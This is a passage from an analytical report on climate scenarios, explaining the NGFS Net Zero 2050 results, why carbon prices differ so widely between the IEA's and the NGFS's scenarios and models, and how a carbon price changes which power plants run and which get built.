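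### Net Zero 2050 in three models

The central banks' counterpart to the NZE is Net Zero 2050. The current version dates from November 2024 and belongs to the fifth set of NGFS scenarios. NGFS (2025) announced a sixth set for 2026, but in July NGFS's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) still listed it as future work, and it was not on the NGFS publications page in late October. The Potsdam institute's project page (PIK, *NGFS VI*) gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for the work.

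According to Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, the modellers start with the net-zero pledges that 14 countries, and the EU and UK as a bloc, had made by March 2024, and assume that each is met on time, between 2050 and 2070. These include the pledge of the United States, whose government has since left the Paris Agreement. The modellers then add a global target of net zero by 2050. Because India has pledged to reach net zero only by 2070, meeting the global target requires either India to cut emissions faster than it promised or other regions to go below zero by 2050. The models calculate which is cheaper.

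*NGFS long-term scenarios, narratives and key findings* (Hayez, Lecuyer and colleagues, 2025) compares results for the Net Zero 2050 scenario from three models, REMIND-MAgPIE, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and GCAM. Warming peaks at about 1.7 °C around mid-century and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100, with a 50 percent chance. The models reach net-zero carbon dioxide at different dates between 2040 and 2060. The scenario lets forests and other land offset emissions from energy, which the NZE does not.

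| Net Zero 2050 | 2020 | 2050, range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of final energy | 20–21% | 50–73% |
| in buildings | 36–38% | 72–88% |
| in industry | 20–23% | 41–69% |
| in transport | 1% | 32–60% |
| Non-fossil share of all other final energy | 7–12% | 27–50% |
| Carbon dioxide from industry, billion tonnes | 9–12 | 1–4 |
| Carbon dioxide from transport, billion tonnes | 7–8 | 1–2 |

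Solar and wind supply 83 to 89 percent of electricity in 2050 in all three models, but the models differ in how they treat everything that doesn't yet run on electricity. GCAM electrifies much of it and leaves much of the remaining fuel fossil. REMIND-MAgPIE and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM electrify less and replace more of the fuel with biomass, hydrogen and synthetic fuels. NGFS attributes the difference partly to assumptions about how much biomass is available and how quickly carbon capture and large-scale electrolysis become cheap. A bank that lends to electric lorry makers and hydrogen producers could draw opposite conclusions about them from the same scenario, depending on which model's results it uses.

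The scenario is also quickly becoming outdated. It assumes coordinated action from 2025 and has solar and wind supplying 45 to 54 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, at least three times their share in 2024. The NGFS classes the scenario as orderly, but Hayez and colleagues concede that after so many years of high emissions, even immediate, cost-effective action would no longer lead to a fully orderly transition.

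### Where ambitious pathways differ

Two pathways can reach the same temperature with very different amounts of carbon dioxide removal. In Net Zero 2050, the modellers excluded direct air capture (machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air) and the spreading of crushed rock that absorbs it, because both face too many hurdles. That leaves forests and BECCS (growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide). Carbon dioxide storage in the models still reaches around 10 billion tonnes a year in the second half of the century, though this total seems to include carbon captured at factories and power plants. Land alone absorbs between 1.5 and 6 billion tonnes a year by 2100.

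BECCS needs land, and bioenergy use triples in Net Zero 2050 while new forests and a growing population compete for the same fields. Two of the models show little effect on crop prices. In GCAM, crop prices roughly double by 2035 and more than triple by 2050, because the price on emissions feeds directly into farmers' costs, whereas in the other two, investment in better yields absorbs the pressure. It is hard to imagine governments keeping a policy that raised crop prices as much as GCAM projects. How feasible this reliance on land looks therefore depends more on the choice of model than on anything in the scenario's storyline.

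Nuclear power hardly grows in Net Zero 2050, mainly because the models assume it stays expensive. In MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, a nuclear plant costs $3,700 to $7,600 per kilowatt in 2050, depending on the region, while solar panels cost $230 to $570. This comparison understates the relative cost of solar, since a reactor runs for far more hours in a year and the solar figure leaves out batteries, but the gap is still wide. The IEA prefers a broader mix, and nuclear output roughly doubles by 2050 in its 2021 roadmap. Both choices are defensible, and the climate goal does not dictate which to make.

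Energy demand may be the most neglected of these choices. In Net Zero 2050, people keep consuming more of most things. Floor space per person grows by 14 to 30 percent by 2050, and distance travelled by 11 to 27 percent. The NGFS also publishes a Low Demand scenario with the same national and global targets, in which people change their behaviour and use less energy. Emissions avoided this way do not have to be captured or removed. Cheap renewables can have a similar effect. The US think tank RMI observes in *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* that as the potential for renewable electricity has risen from one net-zero scenario to the next, the need for carbon capture in the power sector has usually fallen slightly.

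Finally, the cuts have to be divided among regions. A cost-minimising model puts them wherever they are cheapest, which is efficient but not necessarily fair. In the Net Zero 2050 scenario, carbon prices rise steeply everywhere, though further in rich countries. Yet the Middle East and Africa, with some of the lowest carbon prices, have some of the largest GDP losses because their customers stop buying oil and gas. A modeller who wanted rich countries to compensate them would have to add the transfers by hand.

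### Whether 2050 still makes sense as an end date

Critics of fixed end dates point out that every year without a fall in emissions makes the remaining path steeper, until eventually the scenario has no realistic chance of happening. A straight line from 38 billion tonnes to zero in 2050 required cuts of 1.3 billion tonnes a year if they began in 2021. It requires 1.6 billion a year if they begin in 2026, and would require 2 billion if they began in 2031, slightly more than the drop during the pandemic in 2020.

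Measured in tonnes, the NZE requires emissions to fall every year for a quarter of a century by close to the amount they fell in 2020 because of the pandemic. RFF calculates the decline as 13.4 percent a year to 2050, compared with 5 percent in 2020. Those percentages overstate the difference. A constant percentage decline never reaches zero, so the rate depends heavily on how much is left in 2050. A decline of 13.4 percent a year leaves about 1 billion tonnes, and leaving half that would require a decline of almost 16 percent a year. The annual drop in tonnes is still enough to support RFF's conclusion that the 1.5 °C goal is no longer plausible.

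The usual reply is that a normative scenario measures a gap and doesn't predict anything. The IEA says it updates the NZE to show current efforts towards 1.5 °C and the additional efforts needed, and by this standard a widening gap is a finding. Holder (2026), in *UN warns national climate pledges amount to global emissions cuts*, reports a UN estimate that national pledges would reduce global emissions by 6 percent by 2035. On a straight line to zero in 2050, energy emissions would fall by well over a third by then. The two figures cover different gases and may use different base years, but the comparison still gives governments information they need, whether or not anyone expects the gap to close.

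The reply is right in principle, but a gap can only be measured from a fixed point. The IEA has kept the NZE's net-zero date at 2050 and let its peak temperature rise, so a reader who follows only the date sees no slippage between the 2021 and 2026 editions. If the IEA had held total emissions constant, the five lost years on the straight-line path would have moved the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045.

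## Where do the carbon prices in scenarios come from, and why do they differ so much?

Scenarios with similar climate goals can contain very different carbon prices. In the 2025 edition of the IEA's NZE, power companies in rich countries pay $250 a tonne in 2050, while those in some developing countries pay as little as $55. In the NGFS's Net Zero 2050, prices that year range from about $450 to $1,500, depending on the region and the model. Both scenarios reach net-zero carbon dioxide around mid-century and bring warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100, so a difference in ambition can't explain the gap. Much of the gap arises because modellers use "carbon price" to mean different quantities.

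### Three origins

The IEA treats the carbon price as a policy, much like a fuel tax, and its modellers choose a price for each region and year. The prices in the CPS and STEPS follow governments' own schemes, and the IEA's 2026 rules for the CPS exclude even the phase-out of free permits. For the NZE, the modellers instead assume prices that rise rapidly in rich countries and in large emerging economies with net-zero pledges, and stay lower elsewhere.

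In process-based IAMs, the carbon price is usually an output. The modeller limits emissions, and the model calculates the shadow price, which is what it would cost to tighten the limit by one more tonne. In the NGFS scenarios, the shadow price represents the marginal abatement cost (the cost of avoiding the last tonne). It stands for taxes, subsidies and environmental standards together, so a shadow price of $500 doesn't mean that anybody pays a $500 tax.

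Guivarch and Rogelj (2017), in *Carbon price variations in 2°C scenarios explored*, add that the meaning of a carbon price depends on the type of model. In a model that optimises over the whole century, the price is a by-product of the emissions limit. In a model that solves one period at a time, the price represents an actual policy, either a carbon tax or an equivalent permit market, and the modeller adjusts it until emissions hit the target.

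Cost-benefit IAMs such as DICE derive the carbon price from climate damage. The modeller runs the model twice, the second time with one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and adds up the discounted difference in damage. Suppose the extra tonne does $5 of harm every year for a century. That harm is worth about $100 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, $160 at 3 percent and $215 at 2 percent. Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017) used DICE to estimate the social cost of carbon at $31 for a tonne emitted in 2015, rising to about $100 by 2050. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using newer damage estimates and a discount rate of 2 percent. At 1.5 percent, its estimate was $340.

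The three quantities would be equal if governments used only a carbon tax and set their emissions limit at the point where the cost of the last cut equals the damage it avoids. In practice, governments also regulate cars, boilers and power stations directly, and they chose the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets through negotiation rather than by comparing costs and damage. A shadow price for net zero therefore doesn't measure the damage done by a tonne of emissions, and the social cost of carbon, which does, can't be used to work out what price would deliver net zero.

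### Why the price rises at the discount rate

Many shadow prices rise by a constant percentage each year because of how the modeller states the problem. A carbon budget limits cumulative emissions, so a tonne cut in 2030 counts as much as a tonne cut in 2055, and the model can make the cut in whichever year is cheaper.

In a simple example, the world emits in only two periods, 25 years apart. Without climate policy, it emits 40 billion tonnes in each. Its carbon budget for both periods together is 40 billion tonnes, so it has to cut 40 billion of the 80. In each period, the first tonne cut costs nothing, and every billion tonnes cut raises the cost of cutting the next tonne by $5. Cutting 20 billion tonnes in one period therefore raises the marginal cost to $100 a tonne.

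If the cuts are split evenly, 20 billion tonnes are cut in each period and the last tonne costs $100 both times. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $100 in 25 years counts as only about $30 today, so cutting one tonne less now and one more later saves $100 and adds a discounted cost of about $30. The model keeps shifting tonnes to the later period until the last tonne costs the same in both periods after discounting.

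With more than two periods, the model minimises the sum of all yearly costs, each divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* the number of years from the start. At the minimum, the discounted cost of the last tonne is the same in every year. If λ stands for that common value, then:

carbon price in year *t* = λ × (1 + *r*)^*t*

Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who derived it for minerals in 1931. A mine owner will leave ore in the ground only if its price, net of extraction costs, rises as fast as money in the bank grows. A carbon budget is also a fixed stock that people use up, so the same reasoning applies.

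In the example, the later price must be (1 + *r*)^25 times the earlier one. The two prices must also add up to $200, because each is $5 times the number of billion tonnes cut and the cuts total 40 billion. Those two conditions settle everything:

| Discount rate | Price now | Price in 25 years | Cut now, billion tonnes | Cut in 25 years, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $65 | $135 | 13 | 27 |
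| 5% | $46 | $154 | 9 | 31 |

The climate goal, the technologies and their costs are the same in both rows. Raising the discount rate by two percentage points lowers today's price by almost a third and moves 4 billion tonnes of cuts to the later period.

In the example, λ is the added discounted cost of cutting one more tonne, and it equals the current carbon price. If the world had to cut 41 billion tonnes instead of 40, the total cost, discounted at 5 percent, would rise by about $46 billion, or $46 for each extra tonne.

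Waiting saves money only if future costs are discounted. Without discounting, the 5 percent plan costs about $2.6 trillion and the even split $2 trillion. Discounted to the present, the plan costs $0.9 trillion and the even split $1.3 trillion. Whether the plan is cheaper depends on whether a dollar paid by people in 25 years should count as 30 cents today.

Over 75 years, a carbon price of $50 grows to about $460 if it rises by 3 percent a year, and to about $1,900 if it rises by 5 percent. Prices of several thousand dollars at the end of the century can therefore result mostly from compound growth on a modest starting price.

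### Removal and the limit on the peak

Now suppose the example includes carbon dioxide removal, at the same rising cost as cutting emissions, and the budget is tightened to 20 billion tonnes, so that the world has to cut 60 billion of the 80. At 5 percent, the prices become $68 and $232, and the cuts 14 and 46 billion tonnes. Since the world would have emitted only 40 billion tonnes in the later period, a cut of 46 billion means removing a net 6 billion. In the earlier period, the world emits 26 billion tonnes, 6 billion more than its whole budget, and it removes the excess later. At 3 percent, the overshoot is only 0.6 billion tonnes.

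Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues found the same effect in a full model in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019). With a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent raised today's carbon price from $21 to $55. It also cut the overshoot of the budget from 46 to 16 percent, which spares later generations about 300 billion tonnes of net removal. They recommend that modellers use lower rates than usual, to be fair to those generations and consistent with cost-benefit studies.

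A higher discount rate describes investors better. A company that can earn 7 percent elsewhere will not build a wind farm that returns 2 percent, and modellers who ignore this will misjudge what companies do at a given carbon price. Voters also prefer to wait. But these facts about behaviour don't settle how much carbon removal it is fair to leave to people in 2080, and using one rate for both purposes means answering that ethical question with a market rate. Emmerling and colleagues have the stronger argument on the timing of cuts, and modellers can still give companies a higher cost of capital for choices between technologies.

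In the two-period example, the modeller can also avoid the overshoot without changing the discount rate, by requiring that total emissions never exceed 20 billion tonnes. The world then has to cut 20 billion tonnes in the earlier period and 40 billion in the later one, and the prices are $100 and $200. The discount rate is still 5 percent, but the price now rises by only 2.8 percent a year. Hotelling's rule no longer holds because it assumes that cuts can be postponed freely, which the limit on the peak prevents.

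In *Alternative carbon price trajectories can avoid excessive carbon removal* (2021), Strefler, Kriegler and colleagues argue that an exponential price path is optimal only if the world uses up its carbon budget steadily and never refills it. That assumption fails once a model can remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. They propose a price that starts high enough to keep warming within the target and rises more slowly after the world reaches net zero. This path needs less carbon removal and lowers the economic burden late in the century, but requires higher prices in the near term. REMIND-MAgPIE uses a similar path in the NGFS scenarios, with a price that grows exponentially from 2020 to the target year and linearly afterwards.

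### Prices that level off or fall

In MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM's version of Net Zero 2050, regional carbon prices tend to decline after 2070, the date of India's net-zero pledge. A likely reason is that a net-zero pledge limits each year's emissions separately. A country can't meet its 2075 limit with cuts it made in 2060, so the prices in those two years aren't linked. The 2075 price is the cost of cutting the last tonne that year, which falls if technology gets cheaper.

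Daniel, Litterman and Wagner's model in *Declining CO2 price paths* (2019) produces a carbon price that starts high and declines over time. They treat carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative return, and calculate what a risk-averse society should pay to avoid holding it. Because nobody knows how bad the damage will be, cutting emissions early insures against the worst cases. This insurance is worth most at the start, and the expected price falls as people learn how the climate responds and as cutting emissions gets cheaper.

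This doesn't refute Hotelling's rule, which applies when a fixed carbon budget is spread over time. Daniel and colleagues instead weigh emission cuts against uncertain damage, as DICE does in a simpler way. The social cost of carbon in DICE rises, mainly because a larger economy suffers larger losses and each further degree does more harm than the last. Whether prices ought to rise or fall depends on how one treats risk, and Daniel and colleagues stress that their results are sensitive to their inputs. Still, economists disagree even about the direction, which investors who have seen only rising curves may not realize.

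Foresight also changes the shape of the carbon price path. With perfect foresight, a low price in 2030 is enough to change a power company's plans, because the company knows that high prices will follow. Without foresight, the 2030 price must be high enough to change those plans on its own. Guivarch and Rogelj compared six models and found, as expected, that step-by-step models start with higher prices and end with lower ones than models with perfect foresight.

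GCAM appeared to be an exception because it solves step by step but still had an exponential carbon price. Its modellers had imposed that price path from outside the model to keep total discounted costs down. A reader therefore can't tell from a smooth price curve whether the model calculated it or the modellers chose it.

Guivarch and Rogelj conclude that a carbon price can start lower if companies trust that it will rise. A price of $40 can be enough if companies are sure it will reach $150. If they expect the next government to abolish it, they will behave like the companies in a step-by-step model, and the government will need a higher price from the start.

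### Scenario prices side by side

The table lists carbon prices for 2050. The IEA's figures are for electricity generation and come from the 2025 edition of its model documentation. The NGFS quotes its prices in 2010 dollars, and Guivarch and Rogelj use 2005 dollars. US prices rose by roughly 40 percent between 2010 and 2024 and by over 50 percent between 2005 and 2024, so comparing the published numbers directly makes the gap look smaller than it is. The last column corrects approximately for inflation.

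| Scenario | Region | Dollars per tonne in 2050, as published | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | European Union | 87 | 87 |
| CPS | China | 14 | 14 |
| CPS | Japan | 2 | 2 |
| STEPS | European Union | 174 | 174 |
| STEPS | China | 34 | 34 |
| STEPS | Japan | 105 | 105 |
| NZE | Advanced economies with net-zero pledges | 250 | 250 |
| NZE | China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa | 200 | 200 |
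| NZE | Other developing economies | 55–180 | 55–180 |
| Net Zero 2050, three models | OECD countries and the EU | 450–1,500 | 630–2,100 |
| Net Zero 2050, three models | Asia, the Middle East and Africa | 450–1,200 | 630–1,700 |
| 2 °C scenarios, six models | World | 45–1,000 | 70–1,500 |
| DICE, social cost of carbon | World | about 100 | about 140 |

The IEA's price paths differ from Hotelling's in that no single discount rate would produce them, as one would expect of prices that represent policy. In the CPS, every price stays flat from 2035 to 2050. In STEPS, the European price rises only from $89 in 2035 to $92 in 2040, then nearly doubles by 2050. In the NZE, the price in advanced economies rises from $180 in 2035 to $250 in 2050, or about 2.2 percent a year.

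The cut-off date for counting policies can greatly change a scenario's carbon price. Japan's power companies pay $2 a tonne in the CPS and $105 in STEPS, almost entirely because STEPS includes measures that the government had planned but not yet put into force.

The flat European price raises a different problem, because the EU's emissions trading system fixes the number of permits and lets the market set the price. Under rules adopted in 2023, the supply of new permits for power stations and factories shrinks to about zero by 2040. If the law stayed constant, so would that schedule, and one would expect the price to climb unless companies found very cheap ways to do without permits. A modeller who holds the price at $87 is assuming that they do, or that governments loosen the schedule. The rules are also under revision. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026)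 describes a proposal to remodel the system as "an engine for innovation and investment", with a new bank that is to mobilise €100 billion for cleaner industry.

### Why the IEA's prices are so much lower

The main reason is regulation. All the IEA's scenarios contain coal phase-outs, efficiency standards and renewable targets alongside the carbon price, so the IEA warns that "CO2 pricing is not the marginal cost of abatement".

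Suppose a government has to cut 40 billion tonnes in a single year and, on the cost line from the earlier example, the last tonne costs $200. If it uses only a tax, the tax has to be $200. It could instead ban the equipment behind the most expensive 20 billion tonnes, which cost more than $100 each to avoid, and a tax of $100 would bring about the rest. Emissions and the cost of the last tonne are the same in both cases. But with the ban, half of the cuts come from a rule, and their cost is included in the price of goods such as boilers and steel rather than in the carbon price.

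The effect depends on which cuts the rules bring about. If the government had regulated the cheapest 20 billion tonnes, which companies would have cut anyway under a modest tax, it would still have needed a $200 tax to cut the rest. The NZE's low prices make sense if its rules bring about many of the expensive cuts, as bans on new petrol cars or fossil boilers do. The IEA makes this assumption explicit for poorer countries, saying that their prices are lower because they pursue "more direct policies".

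The IEA's table also leaves out an increase in fuel duty that works very much like a carbon price. In the NZE, oil costs $25 a barrel in 2050, against $76 in STEPS, because demand is much lower. People would drive more if petrol were cheaper, so the modellers raise fuel duty until drivers pay at least what they pay in STEPS. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if the duty makes up the whole $51 difference, it is equivalent to a carbon price of nearly $120 a tonne.

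Scenarios also differ in whether their fuel prices include the carbon charge. The IEA's $25 oil price excludes any emissions charge. In REMIND-MAgPIE's version of Net Zero 2050, the oil price rises by 60 percent between 2020 and 2050, but that increase includes the carbon tax as well as the effect of exhausting the cheapest fields. Part of the gap between the two results therefore comes from what each price includes, rather than from different projections of whether oil would be cheap in a net-zero world.

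Regulation explains only part of the gap. The NGFS says prices in Net Zero 2050 are higher than in its earlier scenario sets because emissions have not fallen enough and countries now have less time to meet their targets. Each region with a net-zero pledge also has its own emissions limit, and so its own shadow price. In GCAM, the price in OECD countries and the EU reaches $1,500 because they are further from their goals than other regions.

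The NGFS interprets the shadow price as a stand-in for every climate policy, which causes a difficulty when it passes the price to NiGEM, a model of national economies that calculates the effects on inflation, interest rates and GDP. NiGEM treats the price as a tax that raises revenue, and assumes that governments invest half of the money and use the other half to reduce their debt. Under Net Zero 2050, inflation in the Middle East is initially 3 to 7 percentage points higher than in the baseline, because carbon tax revenue rises faster there than anywhere else.

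If governments relied on vehicle standards and coal phase-outs instead, they would collect no such revenue, and costs would reach households more gradually as they replaced their cars and boilers. The inflation figures therefore depend on governments actually taxing carbon at hundreds of dollars a tonne. A bank that uses them in a stress test should treat them as the results of one policy, and probably not the most likely one.

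A company that tests its projects against a carbon price would overestimate what it is likely to pay if it treated the NGFS's $1,500 as a forecast of a tax. It would also underestimate its risk if it took the IEA's $250 as a full measure of climate policy in the NZE, because a ban can close a plant that could easily have afforded the tax.

### Six models and one target

Carbon prices vary widely even among models that calculate a shadow price in much the same way. Guivarch and Rogelj collected scenarios from six process-based models, all with a better than 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. Prices ran from $15 to $360 a tonne in 2030, from $45 to $1,000 in 2050 and from $140 to $8,300 in 2100. These prices cover all greenhouse gases, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

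They attributed about 90 percent of this variation to the models and only about 10 percent to the SSPs, the assumed storylines about population, income and lifestyles.

That second figure is too low, as Guivarch and Rogelj point out. No modelling team produced a 2 °C scenario for SSP3, the storyline in which countries turn inward and cooperate little. A run with no solution effectively has an infinite carbon price but yields no figure, so the sample leaves out the cases where the target is hardest to meet.

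One model, WITCH, accounts for much of the spread. Modellers classify IAMs by how strongly emissions fall at a given carbon price, and WITCH is the only one of the six with a weak response. Reaching the same target in WITCH takes prices 4 to 10 times as high as in the others. A response can be weak because the model makes it hard to replace one fuel with another or to build new technologies quickly. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether WITCH understates how easily emissions can be cut or the other models overstate it, because comparing their prices can't settle this.

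The prices in the other five models are closer than the ranges suggest. For SSP2, the middle-of-the-road storyline, Guivarch and Rogelj discounted each model's prices at 5 percent a year and averaged them over 2020 to 2100. Five of the six averages were around $20, because low later prices roughly offset high early ones. A price that starts at $20 in 2020 and follows Hotelling's rule at 5 percent would have the same average and reach about $86 in 2050. The five models thus seem to put the overall difficulty at about the same level but time the effort differently, and the timing is what matters to somebody deciding on a power station this year.

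Within each model, assumptions about society still affect the carbon price. In SSP1, where people consume less energy and fewer materials, the price in 2050 is about half that in SSP2 in most models. The reduction is only about 15 percent in WITCH, but about 80 percent in IMAGE, a Dutch model. In the fossil-fuelled SSP5, the price is 10 to 70 percent higher than in SSP2, though only three of the six models covered that storyline.

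SSP4, a scenario of a very unequal world, shows how policy outside the energy system affects the carbon price. Its energy emissions are relatively easy to cut, and in two models its 2050 carbon price is about half that of SSP2. In GCAM, the price is slightly higher than in SSP2. GCAM represents land use in detail, and the scenario's poorer countries have little control over deforestation and farming. Because emissions from these sources continue, the energy system has to cut more to stay within the same limit, and its last tonnes are expensive to cut.

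Delay raises prices as well. If governments act late, prices are lower at first, but the later increase more than makes up for it. A stricter goal also raises prices. An earlier study that Guivarch and Rogelj cite found prices up to two or three times as high for 1.5 °C as for 2 °C, with everything else unchanged.

They conclude that no single price path, or even a corridor of prices, corresponds to the 2 °C target. Later in 2017, a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern nevertheless recommended a corridor of $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030. The two positions are easier to reconcile because the commission made its range conditional on other supportive policies. Like the IEA, it proposed a tax as one part of a package, while most of the models calculated the price needed if it stood for the whole package.

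Models also differ in whether they apply the same carbon price to every country. A uniform price is efficient in textbook theory, but it puts a heavy burden on developing countries. The usual remedy is payments from rich countries, which may be politically impossible at the scale required. Guivarch and Rogelj cite theoretical work showing that without such payments, a uniform price isn't necessarily efficient. The IEA's lower prices for poorer countries are a reasonable response, though they make its figures harder to compare with those from models that minimize global cost.

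### What emitters pay today

The prices that governments charge are far below those in any net-zero scenario. According to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026), the average carbon price is nearly $21 a tonne. There are 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, seven more than a year earlier, and they cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If several large emerging economies go ahead with the schemes they are preparing, the share will rise to about a third. (The IEA's count of such schemes fell from 113 in its 2025 documentation to 87 in 2026. Since the World Bank's count rose, the IEA has presumably changed its way of counting.)

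The average price applies only to the emissions that the schemes cover. Averaged over all emissions, it is about $6 a tonne. Even on covered emissions, governments collect less than the headline price. The world emits roughly 57 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and the schemes cover 29 percent of that, or about 16.5 billion tonnes. Revenue in 2025 was $107 billion, which is between $6 and $7 per covered tonne. Free permits probably explain most of the difference. A steelmaker given free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell the permits it doesn't need, but the government earns nothing from those permits.

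Europe's carbon price is several times the world average. In 2024 and 2025, a permit in the EU's trading system cost roughly €50 to €90 a tonne. In the CPS, the IEA holds the EU price constant at $87, which is within that range, while China's power companies pay $14. A world average hides this spread, and a multinational company may face both prices in the same year.

Direct carbon prices rose by 7 percent in the latest year and have doubled over a decade, which is also about 7 percent a year. If the average price kept doubling every ten years, it would reach about $110 in 2050. That is above the STEPS price for China, below the STEPS price for the EU, and less than half the NZE price for advanced economies.

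The NGFS's Net Zero 2050 scenario has a carbon price of at least $150 in every region by 2030, or about $210 in 2024 dollars. To match it with direct pricing alone, governments would have to raise the average price on covered emissions tenfold within four years and extend it to the 71 percent of emissions that no scheme covers today. The NGFS's Current Policies scenario has a global price of up to $10 in 2030, or about $14 in 2024 dollars. That is more than twice the current average direct price across all emissions, which is $6.

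It makes sense that the NGFS's figure is higher than the World Bank's average of direct carbon prices, because it also represents other climate policies. The World Bank's average leaves out fuel taxes, for example. A litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a duty of 50 cents a litre is equivalent to a carbon price of almost $220 a tonne.

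## How does a carbon price change what gets built?

A carbon price first raises the running costs of plants that burn fossil fuels. That changes which plants run and how much each earns. Owners then close plants that no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep, and developers build different ones. It can take only hours to change which plants run, but it takes decades to replace them. So if investors don't expect a carbon price to last, it can cut emissions quickly and still have little effect on what gets built.

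### From running order to closure

Grid operators generally call on power plants in order of running cost, starting with the cheapest. Economists call this the merit order. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price that all the plants called on receive.

In 2024, according to the IEA, gas in the European Union cost $10.3 per million British thermal units and imported coal cost $112 a tonne. At those prices, fuel costs about $64 per megawatt-hour of electricity for a gas plant that turns 55 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, and about $40 for a coal plant that turns 40 percent. The coal plant emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the gas plant about 0.33.

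| Carbon price, dollars per tonne | Coal plant, running cost per MWh | Gas plant, running cost per MWh | Runs first | Coal plant's margin when gas sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 64 | Coal | 24 |
| 30 | 66 | 74 | Coal | 8 |
| 70 | 100 | 87 | Gas | None |

Gas becomes cheaper to run than coal at a carbon price of about $46 a tonne, which is the $24 difference in fuel cost divided by the 0.52-tonne difference in emissions. But the coal plant can become unprofitable at a price well below that. If it runs for 6,000 hours a year, a carbon price of $30 a tonne cuts its yearly margin from about $140 to about $50 per kilowatt of capacity. If staff and maintenance cost $60 per kilowatt a year, the owner does better to close the plant, even though it still runs ahead of gas.

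Once gas moves ahead of coal in the dispatch order, coal plants also run for fewer hours. The IEA's model divides demand into four segments, from baseload, which lasts more than 5,944 hours a year, to peak load, which lasts less than 782. A plant that moves from baseload to peak load loses over 85 percent of its running time and has to recover its yearly costs in the remaining hours.

The switching price depends heavily on fuel costs. If the price of gas doubled and coal stayed the same, gas power would need a carbon price of nearly $170 to stay cheaper than coal power, about twice the recent price of European permits. This is one reason an energy crisis can undo the effects of climate policy even when the law stays the same.

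Wind farms and nuclear plants gain from a carbon price without receiving a subsidy. A carbon price of $70 raises the price of electricity by $23 in the hours when gas sets it, and a wind farm keeps the whole increase. But the gain shrinks as the policy succeeds, because gas sets the price in fewer hours. In the NGFS's Net Zero 2050 scenario, electricity prices in REMIND-MAgPIE and GCAM rise only until about 2030, then fall as plants with low running costs take over. A developer who assumes a wind farm will earn the extra $23 in every hour of its life will overestimate its revenue.

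### The carbon term in the levelised cost

A developer choosing a new plant has to count construction as well as running costs. With a carbon price, the levelised cost per megawatt-hour is:

levelised cost = (*a* × *K* + *F*) ÷ *H* + *h* × fuel price + *e* × carbon price

*K* is the construction cost per megawatt, *F* the yearly upkeep cost, *H* the number of hours a year the plant runs at full output, *h* the fuel it burns per megawatt-hour and *e* its emissions per megawatt-hour. The factor *a* = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) spreads the construction cost over the plant's life of *n* years at a cost of capital *r*.

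Suppose the gas plant above costs $1,000 per kilowatt to build and $20 a year to maintain, lasts 30 years and has a cost of capital of 8 percent. If it runs for 5,000 hours a year, construction and upkeep come to $22 per megawatt-hour. Adding $64 for fuel and $23 for carbon at $70 a tonne gives $109. If cheaper plants reduce its running time to 2,000 hours, construction and upkeep rise to about $54 and the total to $141. The carbon price affects the total both directly and by changing *H*, so a calculation that keeps the hours fixed omits the second effect.

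When the GEC Model needs new capacity, it compares plants by a "value-adjusted" levelised cost, which corrects the ordinary levelised cost for the value of electricity at the hours when the plant produces it, the plant's contribution to meeting peak demand and its flexibility. Solar panels get a penalty if most of their output comes at midday in a system that already has plenty of solar power. A gas plant that runs only on winter evenings gets a credit. The hourly electricity prices in this calculation depend on running costs, so the carbon price affects the choice through both the gas plant's own cost and the value of other plants' electricity.

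The IEA says the measure reflects the view of planners and not necessarily that of investors, who care only about the revenue they can collect. The measure also leaves out the cost of extending the grid. For some plants, the carbon price doesn't affect whether the model builds them. The model first adds the renewable capacity that government policies require, and it adds nuclear plants only where policy provides for them, so readers can't use IEA results to learn what carbon price would bring nuclear power back.

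### One gas plant in three scenarios

The table applies the running-cost part of the formula to a European gas plant in 2050, using the fuel and carbon prices in the IEA's 2025 documentation. The plant is 55 percent efficient, so it burns about 6.2 MBtu of gas and emits 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. This efficiency is based on the gross energy content of gas, as are the IEA's prices. Manufacturers usually use the net content, which would make it about 61 percent. The last row is for a plant that captures 90 percent of its carbon dioxide, which lowers its efficiency to 48 percent. That row excludes the cost of the capture equipment and of storage.

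| European gas plant in 2050 | CPS | STEPS | NZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas price, dollars per MBtu | 10.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Carbon price, dollars per tonne | 87 | 174 | 250 |
| Fuel cost per MWh | 66 | 52 | 25 |
| Carbon cost per MWh | 29 | 57 | 82 |
| Fuel and carbon together (rounded) | 94 | 109 | 107 |
| The same with carbon capture | 79 | 66 | 38 |

The carbon price nearly triples between the CPS and the NZE, but the plant's running cost rises by only about 14 percent. The running cost is slightly lower in the NZE than in STEPS. Cheaper gas offsets most of the increase in carbon cost, because fuel prices in the IEA's model fall when demand does.

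An analyst therefore can't combine the carbon price from one scenario with the fuel prices from another. The NZE's $250 carbon price with the CPS's gas price gives $148 per megawatt-hour, and the CPS's $87 carbon price with the NZE's gas price gives $53. Neither result belongs to any of the IEA's scenarios. The $148 could be a sensible stress test, because it is roughly what would happen if Europe adopted a $250 carbon price while the rest of the world went on burning gas, but an analyst who uses it should present it as a new scenario.

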